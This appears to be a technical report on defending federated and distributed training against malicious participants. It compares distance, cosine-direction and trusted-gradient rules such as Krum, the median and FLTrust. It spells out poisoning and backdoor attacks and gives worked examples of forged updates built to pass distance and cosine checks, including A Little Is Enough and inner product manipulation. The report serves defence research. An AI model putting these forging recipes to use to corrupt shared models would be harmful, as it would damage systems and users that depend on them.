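# Gradient direction and loss as signals for detecting malicious updates in federated and distributed training

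## What the server sees, and what counts as an abnormal update

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays on many separate devices or with separate organisations. Each participant, such as a phone, a hospital or a bank, computes a correction to the model from its own records and sends only the correction to a central server. The server combines the corrections, changes the model and sends out the new version. Google has trained next-word prediction for its Gboard keyboard this way, and Apple has used the method for speech recognition in Siri. Distributed training is the wider term for any arrangement in which several machines share the work, including machines in a single data centre that all draw on the same data.

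A server that has no access to the data cannot repeat a participant's calculation to check it. A broken device or a hostile operator can therefore send arbitrary numbers, and the server has to evaluate them using the information it has. Researchers have focused mostly on two kinds of evidence, the direction in which an update would push the model and how the model's error changes when the server applies the update. They proposed both as improvements on older rules that consider only the distances between updates.

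### One round of training

A model is a long list of numbers, its parameters, written w. The loss is a number that measures how badly the model does on some data. The gradient of the loss is a vector with one entry per parameter. It points in the direction where the loss rises fastest, so a small step the opposite way lowers the loss. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes many such steps, estimating the gradient for each one from a random sample of the data.

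Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, set out the distributed version as a series of synchronous rounds. In round t the server sends the current parameters w(t) to n participants. Participant i draws a sample of data, computes the gradient gᵢ at w(t) and returns it. The server then averages the gradients and takes one step, whose size depends on a learning rate η:

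w(t+1) = w(t) − η · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

A participant's update is the vector it returns. Honest updates scatter around the true gradient, which is the gradient of the loss over all honest participants' data. No one observes this gradient exactly.

Phones have slow and unreliable connections, so one exchange per gradient step is expensive. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced federated averaging (FedAvg) to get more out of each exchange. The server picks a random fraction of the participants and sends them w(t). Each one runs many SGD steps on its own data, arrives at its own parameters wᵢ, and returns the difference Δᵢ = wᵢ − w(t). The server weights each difference by mᵢ, the number of examples that participant holds, out of m among all those selected:

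w(t+1) = w(t) + η · (m₁Δ₁ + m₂Δ₂ + …) / m

With η = 1 this is the same as averaging the participants' models, which is how McMahan and colleagues wrote it. A participant with 600 examples that works through them 20 times in batches of 50 takes 240 steps, and the server sees only where it ended up. An update of this sort, which summarises several local steps and which the server applies as if it were one gradient, goes by the name pseudo-gradient. (Δᵢ points downhill and a gradient points uphill, so any comparison between the two has to flip one sign.)

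### How one participant can move the average

Suppose five participants train a model with two parameters. Four are honest and send the gradients (1.2, 1.8), (0.8, 2.2), (1.1, 2.1) and (0.9, 1.9), whose average is (1, 2). The fifth is an attacker who wants the server's average to be (−3, −6), which is three times as long as the honest average and points in the opposite direction. For that, all five gradients must add up to (−15, −30). The honest ones add up to (4, 8), so the attacker sends the difference, (−19, −38).

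Blanchard and colleagues proved that if the server combines the participants' vectors using a weighted sum in which every weight is non-zero, one participant who knows the others' vectors can make the result equal any vector they choose.

The vector (−19, −38) is easy to spot because it is 19 times as long as the honest average. Attackers can be less conspicuous, especially when several work together. If four of ten participants are hostile, each can send the honest average reversed and lengthened by half. The ten vectors then average to zero and training stops, although no single vector is unusually long. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) warned specifically about false values that are moderate and hard to detect but still do significant harm.

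### What the attacker wants, knows and controls

The standard worst case is a Byzantine participant, which may send anything, through fault or malice, and may collude with others. The name comes from a parable about generals who must agree on a plan of attack although some are traitors. For untargeted damage, the server does not need to distinguish fault from malice.

An untargeted attack makes the model worse on all inputs. A backdoor attack makes it err on inputs the attacker has chosen and leaves it working normally on the rest. Bagdasaryan, Veit and Hua (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, give as examples an image classifier that assigns a chosen label to pictures with certain features and a word predictor that completes certain sentences with the attacker's word.

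In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training examples, for instance by swapping labels, and the participant's software computes an update from them as usual. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the software and writes the update directly. Model poisoning is stronger because it can produce updates that no training data would. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with the function max(x, y). Its slope in either variable is always 0 or 1, so no choice of examples will produce a slope of 50, but an attacker who edits the update can write 50.

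Theoretical work usually assumes that the attacker knows the server's aggregation rule and the honest updates of the current round, and that all hostile participants coordinate. Several standard attacks need that knowledge. *SoK*, a benchmark of poisoning attacks and defences (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), describes one called A Little Is Enough, in which the attacker computes the mean and standard deviation of the honest updates for each parameter, then sets its own values just inside the normal spread. A weaker and more plausible attacker sees only the global model and the data on the devices it controls, and has to estimate the rest.

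Published experiments differ most from practice in the share of participants they assume are hostile. They commonly set it at 20%, the default in *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* (2025) and in *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 50 defence papers. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that a 25% share would mean 250 million phones for an app with about a billion installations. They argue for assuming at most 0.1% when the attacker only poisons data and 0.01% when it has to break into the devices. Plain averaging often survives such shares, but it can still lose accuracy. In their tests, model poisoning at 0.01% cut accuracy on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters sorted by writer, from 83.4% to 73.4%.

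Their estimate assumes that the operator can keep out fake accounts. If it cannot, large shares become cheap. In the cost model of *Fake or Compromised?* (2024), adding 850 fake clients to 3,400 honest ones gives the attacker a 20% share for $850, while taking over 170 of the 3,400, a 5% share, costs $17,000. At a 5% share, fake clients lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, compared with 3.0 for compromised ones. But a 20% share of fake clients lowered it by 7.5 points and cost a twentieth as much as compromising 5%. So 20% is far too high an estimate for a well-guarded phone network, but quite possible for a system that anyone can join.

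### Rules based on distance

The first robust rules replaced the average with something that a few extreme vectors cannot drag away.

Krum, from Blanchard and colleagues, applies only the update with the lowest score and discards the rest. With n participants, of which at most f are Byzantine, it scores each update by the sum of squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours. The proof requires 2f + 2 < n. Krum counts only near neighbours because, if it counted every distance, some attackers could send remote vectors to shift the overall centre, and another could submit an update exactly at that centre and have it selected. In the example above, the attacker's score is nearly 4,000 while the honest scores are 0.18 or 0.20, and Krum returns (1.1, 2.1).

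The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter across participants. The trimmed mean drops a fixed fraction of each parameter's values at each end and averages the rest. Yin and colleagues analysed both and showed that, for strongly convex losses, the trimmed mean attains the best possible error rate up to logarithmic factors. On the five vectors above, the median gives (0.9, 1.9), and the trimmed mean, dropping one value at each end, gives about (0.93, 1.93). Both are close to the honest average of (1, 2).

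Krum discards nearly all the honest updates, which lowers accuracy. In a comparison by Shejwalkar and colleagues on the CIFAR-10 image set with 1,000 clients, Krum reached 46.9% accuracy, while plain averaging reached 86.6%. Multi-Krum, which averages several selected updates, reached 86.2%. Practitioners generally prefer Multi-Krum, although it had no theoretical guarantee until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) proved it robust in *Byzantine Machine Learning*.

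Zhang and colleagues explain that most of these rules guarantee only that the result lies within some distance of the correct mean, a gap that led researchers to look at direction. Suppose the true gradient has length 1 and the rule guarantees an error of at most 1.5. A result half as long, pointing in the opposite direction, satisfies the guarantee, but applying it raises the loss. The server needs a positive inner product between the result and the true gradient, which means an angle of less than 90 degrees. Blanchard and colleagues proved this for Krum, provided that the noise in honest gradients is small compared with the length of the true gradient.

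### Flagging, down-weighting and limiting damage

"Detecting malicious updates" can refer to three different things, and a result about one of them does not carry over to the others.

Filtering, in the strict sense, flags a participant as malicious and excludes its update, sometimes permanently. Reweighting keeps every participant but gives suspicious updates less influence, for example by weighting each update in proportion to how well it agrees with a gradient the server trusts. Robust aggregation limits the influence of any participant and need not identify attackers. Examples include the median and norm bounding, which shortens every update longer than a threshold to that threshold. With a threshold of 2.5 in the five-participant example, the honest vectors pass unchanged, the attacker's shrinks to about (−1.1, −2.2), and the average is roughly (0.58, 1.15). The resulting step is a little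 over half as long as it should be but still points the right way.

Published taxonomies group defenses differently from this report. Khan and colleagues classify Krum and the trimmed mean as filtering because both discard values. But Krum rejects n − 1 updates in every round, most of them honest, so rejection by Krum is not evidence that an update is malicious.

Only methods that flag participants have detection error rates in the ordinary sense. The false positive rate is the share of honest participants flagged, and the false negative rate is the share of malicious participants missed. Neither rate is enough to judge a detector by itself, because a detector that never flags anyone has a false positive rate of zero but misses every attacker. A detector's usefulness also depends on how many participants are malicious. Suppose it wrongly flags 5% of honest participants and misses 10% of attackers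 in a population of a million. If 20% are malicious, it flags 220,000 participants, about 82% of whom are malicious. If 0.1% are malicious, it flags about 50,850, more than 98% of whom are honest. A detector that performs well at the usual 20% could therefore be unusable at the shares Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic.

### Honest participants with rare data

Most guarantees for these rules assume that honest updates cluster together. This is reasonable when the data are IID (independent and identically distributed), so that each participant holds a random sample of the whole. In federated learning the data are normally non-IID, meaning that their distribution differs from one participant to another. For example, a phone holds one person's messages, and a hospital holds scans of its own patients. Experimenters imitate this by splitting a standard dataset unevenly, often with a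 Dirichlet distribution, where a smaller parameter α makes the split more uneven. At low α some participants hold only a few classes, and *SpectralKrum* (2025) notes that their gradients "point in legitimately different directions".

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, illustrate the problem with a one-dimensional example. Half the participants, give or take one, hold the value +1 and the rest hold −1. The true mean is close to 0, but Krum and the median return +1 or −1 because no participant is near the mean. The researchers then trained a digit classifier on data in which each successive class was rarer than the last, with 20 participants and no attacker. On non-IID data, plain averaging reached 98.75% accuracy, Krum 89.90% and the coordinate-wise median 80.36%. Models trained with the robust rules had learned only the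 two or three most common digits. Each honest update that Krum excluded was in effect a false positive, and these exclusions hurt the participants whose data the model most lacked.

A larger batch brings honest gradients closer together when the data is IID, but it cannot remove the differences that arise when participants hold different classes. An attacker can exploit these differences without sending an update that looks false. In the mimic attack, also from Karimireddy and colleagues, the Byzantine participants all copy one honest participant's update, which over-represents that participant's data. The server cannot tell the copies from the original by their content. With 5 attackers among 25 participants and non-IID data, Krum's accuracy fell to 37.33%, while plain averaging kept 92.73%.

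They address this by averaging updates in small random groups before applying the robust rule. This makes the rule's inputs more alike, but one attacker contaminates the average of its whole group, so the contaminated share of the inputs can grow in proportion to the group size.

### The two families of signals

The first family uses direction. Its usual measure is cosine similarity, the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

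cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at a right angle and −1 when they are opposite, whatever their lengths. The attacker's update (−19, −38) has a cosine of exactly −1 with the honest average, and shrinking it to an ordinary size would not change that. The second family of signals uses the loss. The server can apply one participant's update by itself and record how far the loss falls on some chosen data, which gives that update a loss score. It can also track the loss over many rounds to estimate how far training has progressed and what honest updates should look like at that stage.

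| Signal | What the server compares | What it needs besides the updates |
|---|---|---|
| Direction, trusted gradient | Each update with a reference gradient, the server's own estimate of the true gradient | Usually a small clean dataset on the server |
| Direction, other participants | Updates of the same round with one another | Enough honest participants whose data are alike |
| Direction, past updates | This round's update with earlier ones | Stored history, and often participants who return under the same identity |
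| Change in loss | Loss before and after applying one update | Evaluation data, and an extra evaluation for each participant |
| Current loss | Loss across rounds | A loss measurement that the attacker cannot falsify |

Participants, rather than the server, can supply the evaluation data. In *Shielding Collaborative Learning* (2019), randomly chosen participants test one another's updates on their own data. This works best when the data are IID, and a tester could lie. Self-reported losses are even weaker evidence. In the threat model of *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025), an attacker can falsify both the gradient and the loss it sends.

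Judging participants one by one also requires readable individual updates, which large deployments often withhold because an update can leak private data. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only the sum of many updates. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) reports that Google used it in training Gboard language models. The protocol works well for sums, but it is unclear whether robust aggregation rules are compatible with existing versions, according to *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026). Some researchers try to work around this limit by computing similarities on encrypted updates or by testing participants in groups. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) reviews both approaches.

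*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer Google system in which phones upload encrypted training data that only approved programs inside protected server hardware can decrypt. The server computes the gradients, so a hostile phone can falsify its data but can no longer choose its update directly. An approved program could in principle also run direction or loss checks on each participant's contribution without showing it to the operator.

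## How far honest gradients agree on a direction

A test that rejects updates for pointing the wrong way relies on honest updates pointing roughly the same way, but their agreement is often weak. Each participant estimates the gradient from a small sample of data, and in a model with millions of parameters the sampling error can be several times as long as the true gradient. Two honest participants may then send nearly perpendicular updates. The ratio of sampling error to gradient length is the main factor in how closely honest updates agree, and it also determines how much an attacker can hide.

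### The variance-to-norm ratio

Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD*, define the variance-to-norm ratio of an honest gradient g as

r = √(E‖g − G‖²) / ‖G‖

where G is the true gradient and E is the average over random samples of data. The numerator is the typical length of the noise and the denominator is the length of the signal, so r = 3 means that the noise is three times as long as the gradient it obscures.

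The expected cosine similarity follows from r if the noise is at right angles to G. In a space of many dimensions this is nearly true of random noise, because very little of it falls along any one direction. Set ‖G‖ = 1 and write g = G + e, where e has length r. The inner product of g and G is then 1, and by Pythagoras g has length √(1 + r²), so

cos(g, G) = 1 / √(1 + r²)

For two honest gradients g₁ and g₂, the noise vectors are independent, which puts them at right angles to each other as well as to G. The inner product is again 1, but now both vectors have length √(1 + r²):

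cos(g₁, g₂) = 1 / (1 + r²)

If the true gradient has length 1 and the noise has length 3, an honest update has a cosine of 0.32 with the true gradient (an angle of 72 degrees), and two honest updates have a cosine of 0.10 with each other (84 degrees).

| Ratio r | Cosine with the true gradient | Cosine between two honest gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.997 | 0.994 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
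| 10 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

A low cosine can still be informative. If noise of length 3 spreads evenly over a million dimensions, its component along G is typically only 0.003. Honest updates then all score very close to 0.32, and a reversed one, at −0.32, is obvious. The cosine is less reliable when the noise concentrates in a few directions that include G. If the same noise spreads over nine dimensions, its component along G is about 1, as large as the signal, and roughly one honest update in six would have a negative cosine.

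### A forged update with an honest cosine

Suppose an attacker sends a vector with a component of 0.5 along the true gradient, half that of an honest update, and a shift of 1.5 at a right angle to it. The vector has length √(0.25 + 2.25) = 1.58, so its cosine with the true gradient is 0.5 / 1.58 = 0.32, the same as an honest update's. Its cosine with each honest update is 0.10, the same as between two honest updates. No threshold on either cosine can separate the forgery from the honest updates, even if the server knew the true gradient.

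The difference shows up only in the average. Suppose 20 of 100 participants collude and send this vector. The noise of the 80 honest participants largely cancels, leaving about 3 × √80 / 100 = 0.27 in a direction that changes at random from round to round. The colluders contribute 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.30 in a direction they choose, and they can keep it the same every round so that the shifts accumulate. The useful part of the step shrinks only from 1 to 0.9.

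### Two attacks from 2019

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) introduced the attack of that name, in which every hostile participant sends μ + zσ for each parameter, where μ and σ are the honest mean and standard deviation. The attacker wants the largest z that still leaves a few honest participants further out. If 24 of 50 participants are hostile, for example, the attacker needs two honest values beyond its own to control the median. That leaves 48 of 50, or 0.96, on the near side, and a table of the normal distribution gives z = 1.75.

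This calculation assumes that the honest values of each parameter are independent draws from one roughly normal distribution. The same assumption makes the attack practical, because if everyone's data look alike, the attacker can estimate μ and σ from the machines it controls, without seeing anyone else's updates.

When 20% of participants were corrupt, a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy fell by 50%, though the exact drop depended on the aggregation rule. The model reached 59.6% without an attack. When the corrupt participants shifted every parameter by one standard deviation, accuracy dropped by 66% under Krum, 45% under the trimmed mean and 52% under Bulyan, which selects updates with Krum and then trims them. These drops must be relative, since a 66-point drop would exceed the original 59.6%, so accuracy under Krum ended at about 20%. Accuracy fell least under plain averaging, by 28%, because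 averaging diluted the shift to a fifth of a standard deviation, whereas Krum could use a forged update undiluted.

The geometry explains why Krum did so badly. In the example with r = 3, a shift of one standard deviation in every parameter has length 3, so the forged update is exactly as far from the honest mean as a typical honest update is. It is also as far from each honest update as the honest updates are from one another. But the forged copies are at distance zero from each other, so they get lower Krum scores than any honest update.

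A cosine test does no better. Standard deviations are all positive while the entries of a gradient have mixed signs, so the shift is usually nearly perpendicular to G, and the cosine between the forged update and G is about 1 / √(1 + z²r²). At z = 1 this is 0.32, the same as for an honest update. At z = 0.5 it is 0.55, so the test would rate the forged update above the honest ones. If the attacker instead gave each parameter's shift the sign that opposes the gradient, the cosine would turn negative once z was large enough, and a direction test would catch it.

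*Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) describes an attack in which every hostile participant sends the honest mean multiplied by −ε, a vector that points in exactly the opposite direction to the mean and can be very short. The method is called inner product manipulation because it aims to make the inner product between the server's result and the true gradient negative.

A distance rule can accept a vector that points backward. With r = 3 and ε = 0.1, the forged vector's distance from an honest update is √(1.1² + 3²) = 3.20, while honest updates are √(3² + 3²) = 4.24 from one another. The forged vector is closer because it contains no noise of its own, and in this example it stays closer for any ε below 2. Xie and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 fit this pattern. With 11 of 25 participants hostile, Krum failed at small values of ε and at ε = 1, but withstood ε = 10. Two years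 earlier, Blanchard and colleagues had found Krum safe against a reversed gradient, but they had scaled the vector to a large length.

The coordinate-wise median has the opposite weakness. With 12 of 25 participants hostile, long backward vectors made it fail, and training stopped making progress even when the attackers sent only zeros. For example, if three honest values are −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 and two attackers send −4 and −2, the median is −0.1, although the honest mean is +0.1. Both experiments used nearly the largest hostile share these rules allow, so they show that the rules can fail but not how often they would fail at realistic shares.

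Checking the sign of the cosine defeats this attack at any ε, because rescaling a vector does not change its direction. The forged update has a cosine of −1 with the true gradient. Its cosine with a single honest gradient, the noisiest reference a server might use, is −0.32, compared with +0.10 for honest updates.

| Update (r = 3) | Distance to an honest update | Cosine with the true gradient | Cosine with an honest update |
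|---|---|---|---|
| Another honest update | 4.24 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| A Little Is Enough, z = 1 | 4.24 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| A Little Is Enough, z = 0.5 | 3.35 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| Inner product manipulation, ε = 0.1 | 3.20 | −1 | −0.32 |
| Inner product manipulation, ε = 10 | 11.40 | −1 | −0.32 |

Guerraoui and colleagues write both attacks as the honest mean plus a multiple of an attack vector. A Little Is Enough uses the negative of the standard deviation as that vector, which shifts the update sideways and gets past both distance and cosine tests. Inner product manipulation uses the negative of the mean, and a short vector in that backward direction gets past distance tests but not cosine tests. A server can block the backward attack by adding a sign-of-cosine test to a distance rule, but an attacker who knows about the test can switch to the sideways shift.

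### How noisy real gradients are

Aach, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenGNS*, tracked a closely related quantity, the gradient noise scale, through 433 training runs. It is the total variance of the gradient computed from one example, divided by ‖G‖². Averaging over a batch of B examples divides the variance by B, so

r = √(noise scale / B)

and the cosine between two honest gradients becomes B / (B + noise scale). A batch one ninth the size of the noise scale gives r = 3.

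We can estimate the noise scale without observing G by measuring gradients at two batch sizes. The expected squared length of a gradient is ‖G‖² plus the variance term divided by B, so measuring it at a small and a large B gives two equations in two unknowns. Single estimates are erratic, so *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) averaged over 4,096 batches before taking the ratio for the open language models OLMo 1B and 7B. In a data centre, the measurement takes almost no extra computation, since the machines' individual gradients serve as the small batches and their average as the large one. However, hostile machines can distort the estimate by sending vectors of false length.

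Aach and colleagues found the largest noise scales, up to about a million tokens, in GPT-style language models of 22 million to 1 billion parameters. The values reached tens of thousands of images for image classifiers and hundreds for image-generating diffusion models. At a noise scale of a million tokens, a participant that computes its gradient on 32,768 tokens has a ratio of 5.5. That gradient has a cosine of about 0.18 with the true gradient and 0.03 with another honest participant's gradient. A classifier with a noise scale of 20,000 images, trained in batches of 50, has a ratio of 20, which is the bottom row of the first table above.

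These figures describe well-tuned runs at particular moments. Multiplying the learning rate by 8 or 16 changed one language model's measured noise scale by nearly a factor of ten, and therefore the ratio by a factor of about three. At equal loss, the noise scale stayed roughly the same across model sizes, which suggests that a ratio measured on a small model can guide the choice of batch size for a larger one. *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (2026) studied only the numerator, the gradient noise. The researchers moved OLMo2 models to random points at increasing distances from their starting parameters, without training them, and found that the noise grew with distance. The ratio can therefore rise during training as the noise grows and, late in training, the gradients shrink.

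Guerraoui and colleagues give the standard condition for a robust aggregation rule, which is that the ratio r must not exceed a constant that depends on the rule, the number of participants n and the number f that may be Byzantine. If the condition holds, the expected result of the aggregation stays at an acute angle to the true gradient whatever the attackers send. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a rule may still work when it fails, but without the guarantee. For minimum-diameter averaging (MDA), which averages the n − f updates that lie closest together, the constant is (n − f) / (√8 · f). With 20 participants, this is 6.7 for one attacker, 1.4 for four and 0.5 for eight. If r = 3, MDA with 20 participants has a guarantee against two attackers but not three.

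*Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019) compared such limits with ratios measured over the first 100 steps of training an image classifier. MDA met its condition with one attacker at a batch size of 32, but with five attackers it failed to meet it even at 256, the largest batch size tested. Multi-Krum never met its condition. For 18 participants with 5 attackers, the paper derives a limit of about 0.08 for Multi-Krum from Krum's proof. At that ratio, honest gradients typically lie within 5 degrees of the true one. A participant with r = 3 would need a batch about 1,400 times larger to reach it. MDA also failed in practice when 8 of 20 participants used the A Little Is Enough attack, which lowered the model's accuracy from 67% to around 40%.

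Differential privacy makes the ratio worse because participants add random noise to their gradients, so that an observer cannot infer much about any one training example. Guerraoui and colleagues show that the variance of this noise grows with the number of parameters, and that the batch size must grow with the square root of that number to preserve the guarantee of resilience to attackers. For ResNet-50, an image model with 25.6 million parameters, they calculate that the batch must contain more than 5,000 examples. They also trained a model with only 69 parameters, using 11 participants, 5 of them attackers. A batch of 50 was enough for either privacy or resilience alone, but achieving both took a batch of 500.

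Some systems send only the sign of each parameter's gradient and let the server take a majority vote. An attacker then can't control the length of its update, and the worst it can do is vote against the true sign everywhere. Mengoli, Moll and colleagues (2025), in *On the Byzantine Fault Tolerance of signSGD with Majority Vote*, proved that training still converges if the share of hostile participants is below 1 − 1/(2p), where p is the probability that an honest participant gets a sign right. If honest participants were always right, the vote could tolerate nearly half being hostile. They also showed that the chance of a wrong sign is at most ½ − S / (2√(4 + S²)), where S is the size of the gradient in one parameter divided by its noise. When signal and noise spread evenly over the parameters, S = 1/r. By this bound, honest participants are right at least 58% of the time at r = 3, and the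 tolerated share falls to about 14%. At r = 10, it is under 5%.

### Averaging the noise over time

Bigger batches cost more computation in every round. A cheaper remedy is for participants to smooth their gradients over time and send a running average, called momentum:

m(t) = β · m(t−1) + (1 − β) · g(t)

*Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-Resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent* (El Mhamdi et al., 2021) proposed having participants apply momentum as a defence. With plain averaging, it makes no difference whether the participants or the server apply momentum. It matters with a robust rule, because momentum applied by the participants gives the rule vectors that agree more closely. If the true gradient barely changes over the period of averaging, momentum multiplies the variance of the noise by (1 − β)/(1 + β). At β = 0.9, this reduces a noise-to-gradient ratio of 3 to 0.69 and raises the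 cosine between two honest participants' vectors from 0.10 to 0.68.

El Mhamdi and colleagues tested participant-side momentum in 3,680 training runs. It raised the best accuracy in every case where an attack had cut it by at least 20%, and in more than 60% of those cases it recovered at least 20%.

The theory took longer to settle. According to *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022), one early proof for momentum covered centred clipping, a rule that required the server to know the variance of the gradients in advance. The 2022 paper instead gives a criterion that a rule can satisfy whatever the distribution of honest gradients. In *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (2026), participants apply momentum twice. With slow averaging, this leaves about half the variance that single momentum does, which divides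 the ratio by a further √2.

*Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) extends momentum-based defence to Muon, an optimiser that orthogonalises each momentum matrix before applying it. The step therefore no longer points along the aggregated momentum, so the aggregate has to meet a different condition. The proof measures errors in the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, instead of ordinary length. Its bounds imply that a small enough step lowers the loss if the error in the aggregated momentum is less than half the size of the true gradient, both measured in that norm. A cosine threshold tuned for SGD has no such guarantee under Muon.

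### When participants hold different data

Everything so far treats disagreement as sampling noise. In *Federated Variance-Reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent with Robustness to Byzantine Attacks*, Wu, Ling and colleagues (2019) separated it into the noise within each participant and the variation between participants' average gradients. They proved that the squared error of the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all updates, is at most a factor times the sum of these two parts. The factor grows with the share of hostile participants, from about 7 at 20% to 36 at 40%. They then reduced the noise within each participant by having it store a past gradient for every example it holds and use the stored gradients to correct new ones.

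Neither that correction nor momentum removes the second part. If ζ is the typical distance between one participant's average gradient and the true gradient, then

r² = (noise scale / B) + (ζ / ‖G‖)²

and the last term remains however large B becomes. Suppose ζ is twice the length of the true gradient and the differences are at right angles to it. Participants with unlimited data and computing power would still have a cosine of only 0.45 with the true gradient and, if their differences are unrelated, 0.20 with each other.

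Karimireddy and colleagues proved that this disagreement limits what any algorithm can achieve from the participants' information alone. A one-dimensional example shows why. Suppose 90 of 100 participants send the value 0 and ten send the value a. The true mean is 0.1a if the ten are honest and hold rare data, and 0 if they are attackers. The server receives the same numbers either way, so it has to give the same answer. The best compromise, 0.05a, is off by 0.05a in both cases. In the first case ζ² is 0.09a², so the squared error, 0.0025a², is about 0.028ζ².

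Their theorem generalises this to whole training runs. If a share δ of participants may be Byzantine, then for any training algorithm there are smooth, strongly convex honest loss functions on which it ends at a point where the gradient's squared length is at least a constant times δζ². More rounds or more gradients per round do not lower this bound. The same researchers showed that robust aggregation of momenta reaches this order of error, so the bound is tight up to a constant factor.

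Krum and the median alone often fall well short of the limit, but practical methods can still improve on them. Karimireddy and colleagues average updates in random groups before aggregating them. With groups of two, the smallest size, this raised Krum's accuracy under the mimic attack on non-IID data from 37% to 53%, and the coordinate-wise median's from 64% to 79%. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) points out that random groups offer no worst-case guarantee, because an unlucky grouping may leave the differences between updates as large as before. It instead replaces each update with the average of its nearest neighbours, and this estimated the honest mean more accurately throughout its experiments.

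The first of two ways around the limit is to make a stronger assumption about the data, namely that participants' gradients differ by no more than a fixed multiple of the true gradient's length, so that ζ shrinks as training converges. An overparameterised model, one large enough to fit every participant's data at once, can satisfy this, and Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training then converges to a point where the gradient is zero, provided the multiple is small enough. With 10% hostile participants and an aggregation rule whose error constant is 1, it must be below about 0.41, which keeps honest participants' full gradients, on average, within roughly 22 degrees of the true one. The gradients of participants who hold only one or two classes each may be much further from the true one than that.

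The other way is to give the server information that does not come from the participants. In the one-dimensional example, a small clean sample of the whole population's data would show whether the rare examples exist, and therefore whether the ten unusual values could be honest.

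## Direction compared with a trusted gradient

If the server holds a small clean sample of data, it can compute its own gradient and compare every update with it. This comparison does not depend on the majority of participants, so in principle it still works when most of them are hostile. The best-known method of this kind is *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020).

### FLTrust step by step

Before training starts, the operator collects a root dataset, a small clean set of examples for the same task. The default size is 100. For a digit classifier, the operator could hire people to label some digits. For Gboard, Cao and colleagues suggest the typing of Google's own employees. Each round then has four steps:

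1. The participants train on their own data and return their updates g₁ … gₙ. The server runs the same procedure on the root data and obtains g₀.
2. The server gives each update a trust score, TSᵢ = max(0, cos(gᵢ, g₀)).
3. It rescales each update to the length of its own: ḡᵢ = gᵢ · ‖g₀‖ / ‖gᵢ‖.
4. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by trust score, and moves the model along the result:

g = (TS₁ḡ₁ + … + TSₙḡₙ) / (TS₁ + … + TSₙ)

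Suppose the server's own update is (3, 4), which has length 5, and three participants reply. One of them, C, is malicious and sends a long vector in the opposite direction.

| Participant | Update | Cosine with g₀ | Trust score | Rescaled update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 3) | 0.96 | 0.96 | (4, 3) |
| B | (0, 2) | 0.80 | 0.80 | (0, 5) |
| C | (−30, −40) | −1 | 0 | (−3, −4), weight zero |

The weighted average is (2.18, 3.91), close to the server's own direction. Plain averaging would have given (−8.7, −11.7).

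Without the cut-off at zero, C would keep its weight of −1. This would turn its backward vector forward but also shrink the divisor from 1.76 to 0.76, giving a step of (9.0, 14.3), more than three times as long as g₀. With a second participant like C, the divisor would be −0.24 and the step (−41, −62). When Cao and colleagues removed the cut-off in a test on handwritten digits, the error rate rose from 5% to 28% without any attacker and to 90% or more under every attack.

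Rescaling stops a participant from dominating the round with a long update. Without it, an attack that multiplies a backdoored update by the number of participants raised the error to 94%. A variant that shortened long updates but did not stretch short ones had an error of 6% in every test, so the stretching adds little.

FLTrust leaves the server's update, g₀, out of the average. The 100 root examples are enough to judge clients' updates but too few to learn the task from, since training on them alone gave an error of 21%. Adding g₀ to the average with a score of 1 left the error at 7% without an attack but raised it to 94% under an attack designed for FLTrust. The formula doesn't cover rounds in which every score is zero. *Federated Art Chase* (2026), which uses FLTrust to protect federated fine-tuning, has the server apply g₀ in those rounds. Its root data was easy to obtain because the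 provider had already trained the model on clean images and kept back 1,000 of them.

### Results on six datasets

Cao and colleagues used IID and non-IID versions of the MNIST digits, Fashion-MNIST clothing pictures, CIFAR-10, images of tissue samples, and smartphone sensor readings from 30 people. Most runs had 100 participants, 20 of them malicious. The table gives error rates on CIFAR-10, the dataset on which the older robust rules generally did worst. Three of the four FLTrust researchers had earlier helped design the Trim attack, which targets the trimmed mean and the median. Under this attack, those two rules had an error of only 13% on the IID digits.

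| Rule | No attack | Trim attack | Attack optimised against FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 16% | 81% | 90% |
| Krum | 54% | 51% | 58% |
| Trimmed mean | 24% | 72% | 69% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 25% | 75% | 82% |
| FLTrust | 18% | 20% | 20% |

On all six datasets, FLTrust's error under untargeted attacks was at most 4 percentage points above that of plain averaging without an attack. The main experiments used exactly 100 root examples, although the abstract refers to fewer than 100. When the researchers varied the number from 50 to 500 on the non-IID digits, 100 was enough.

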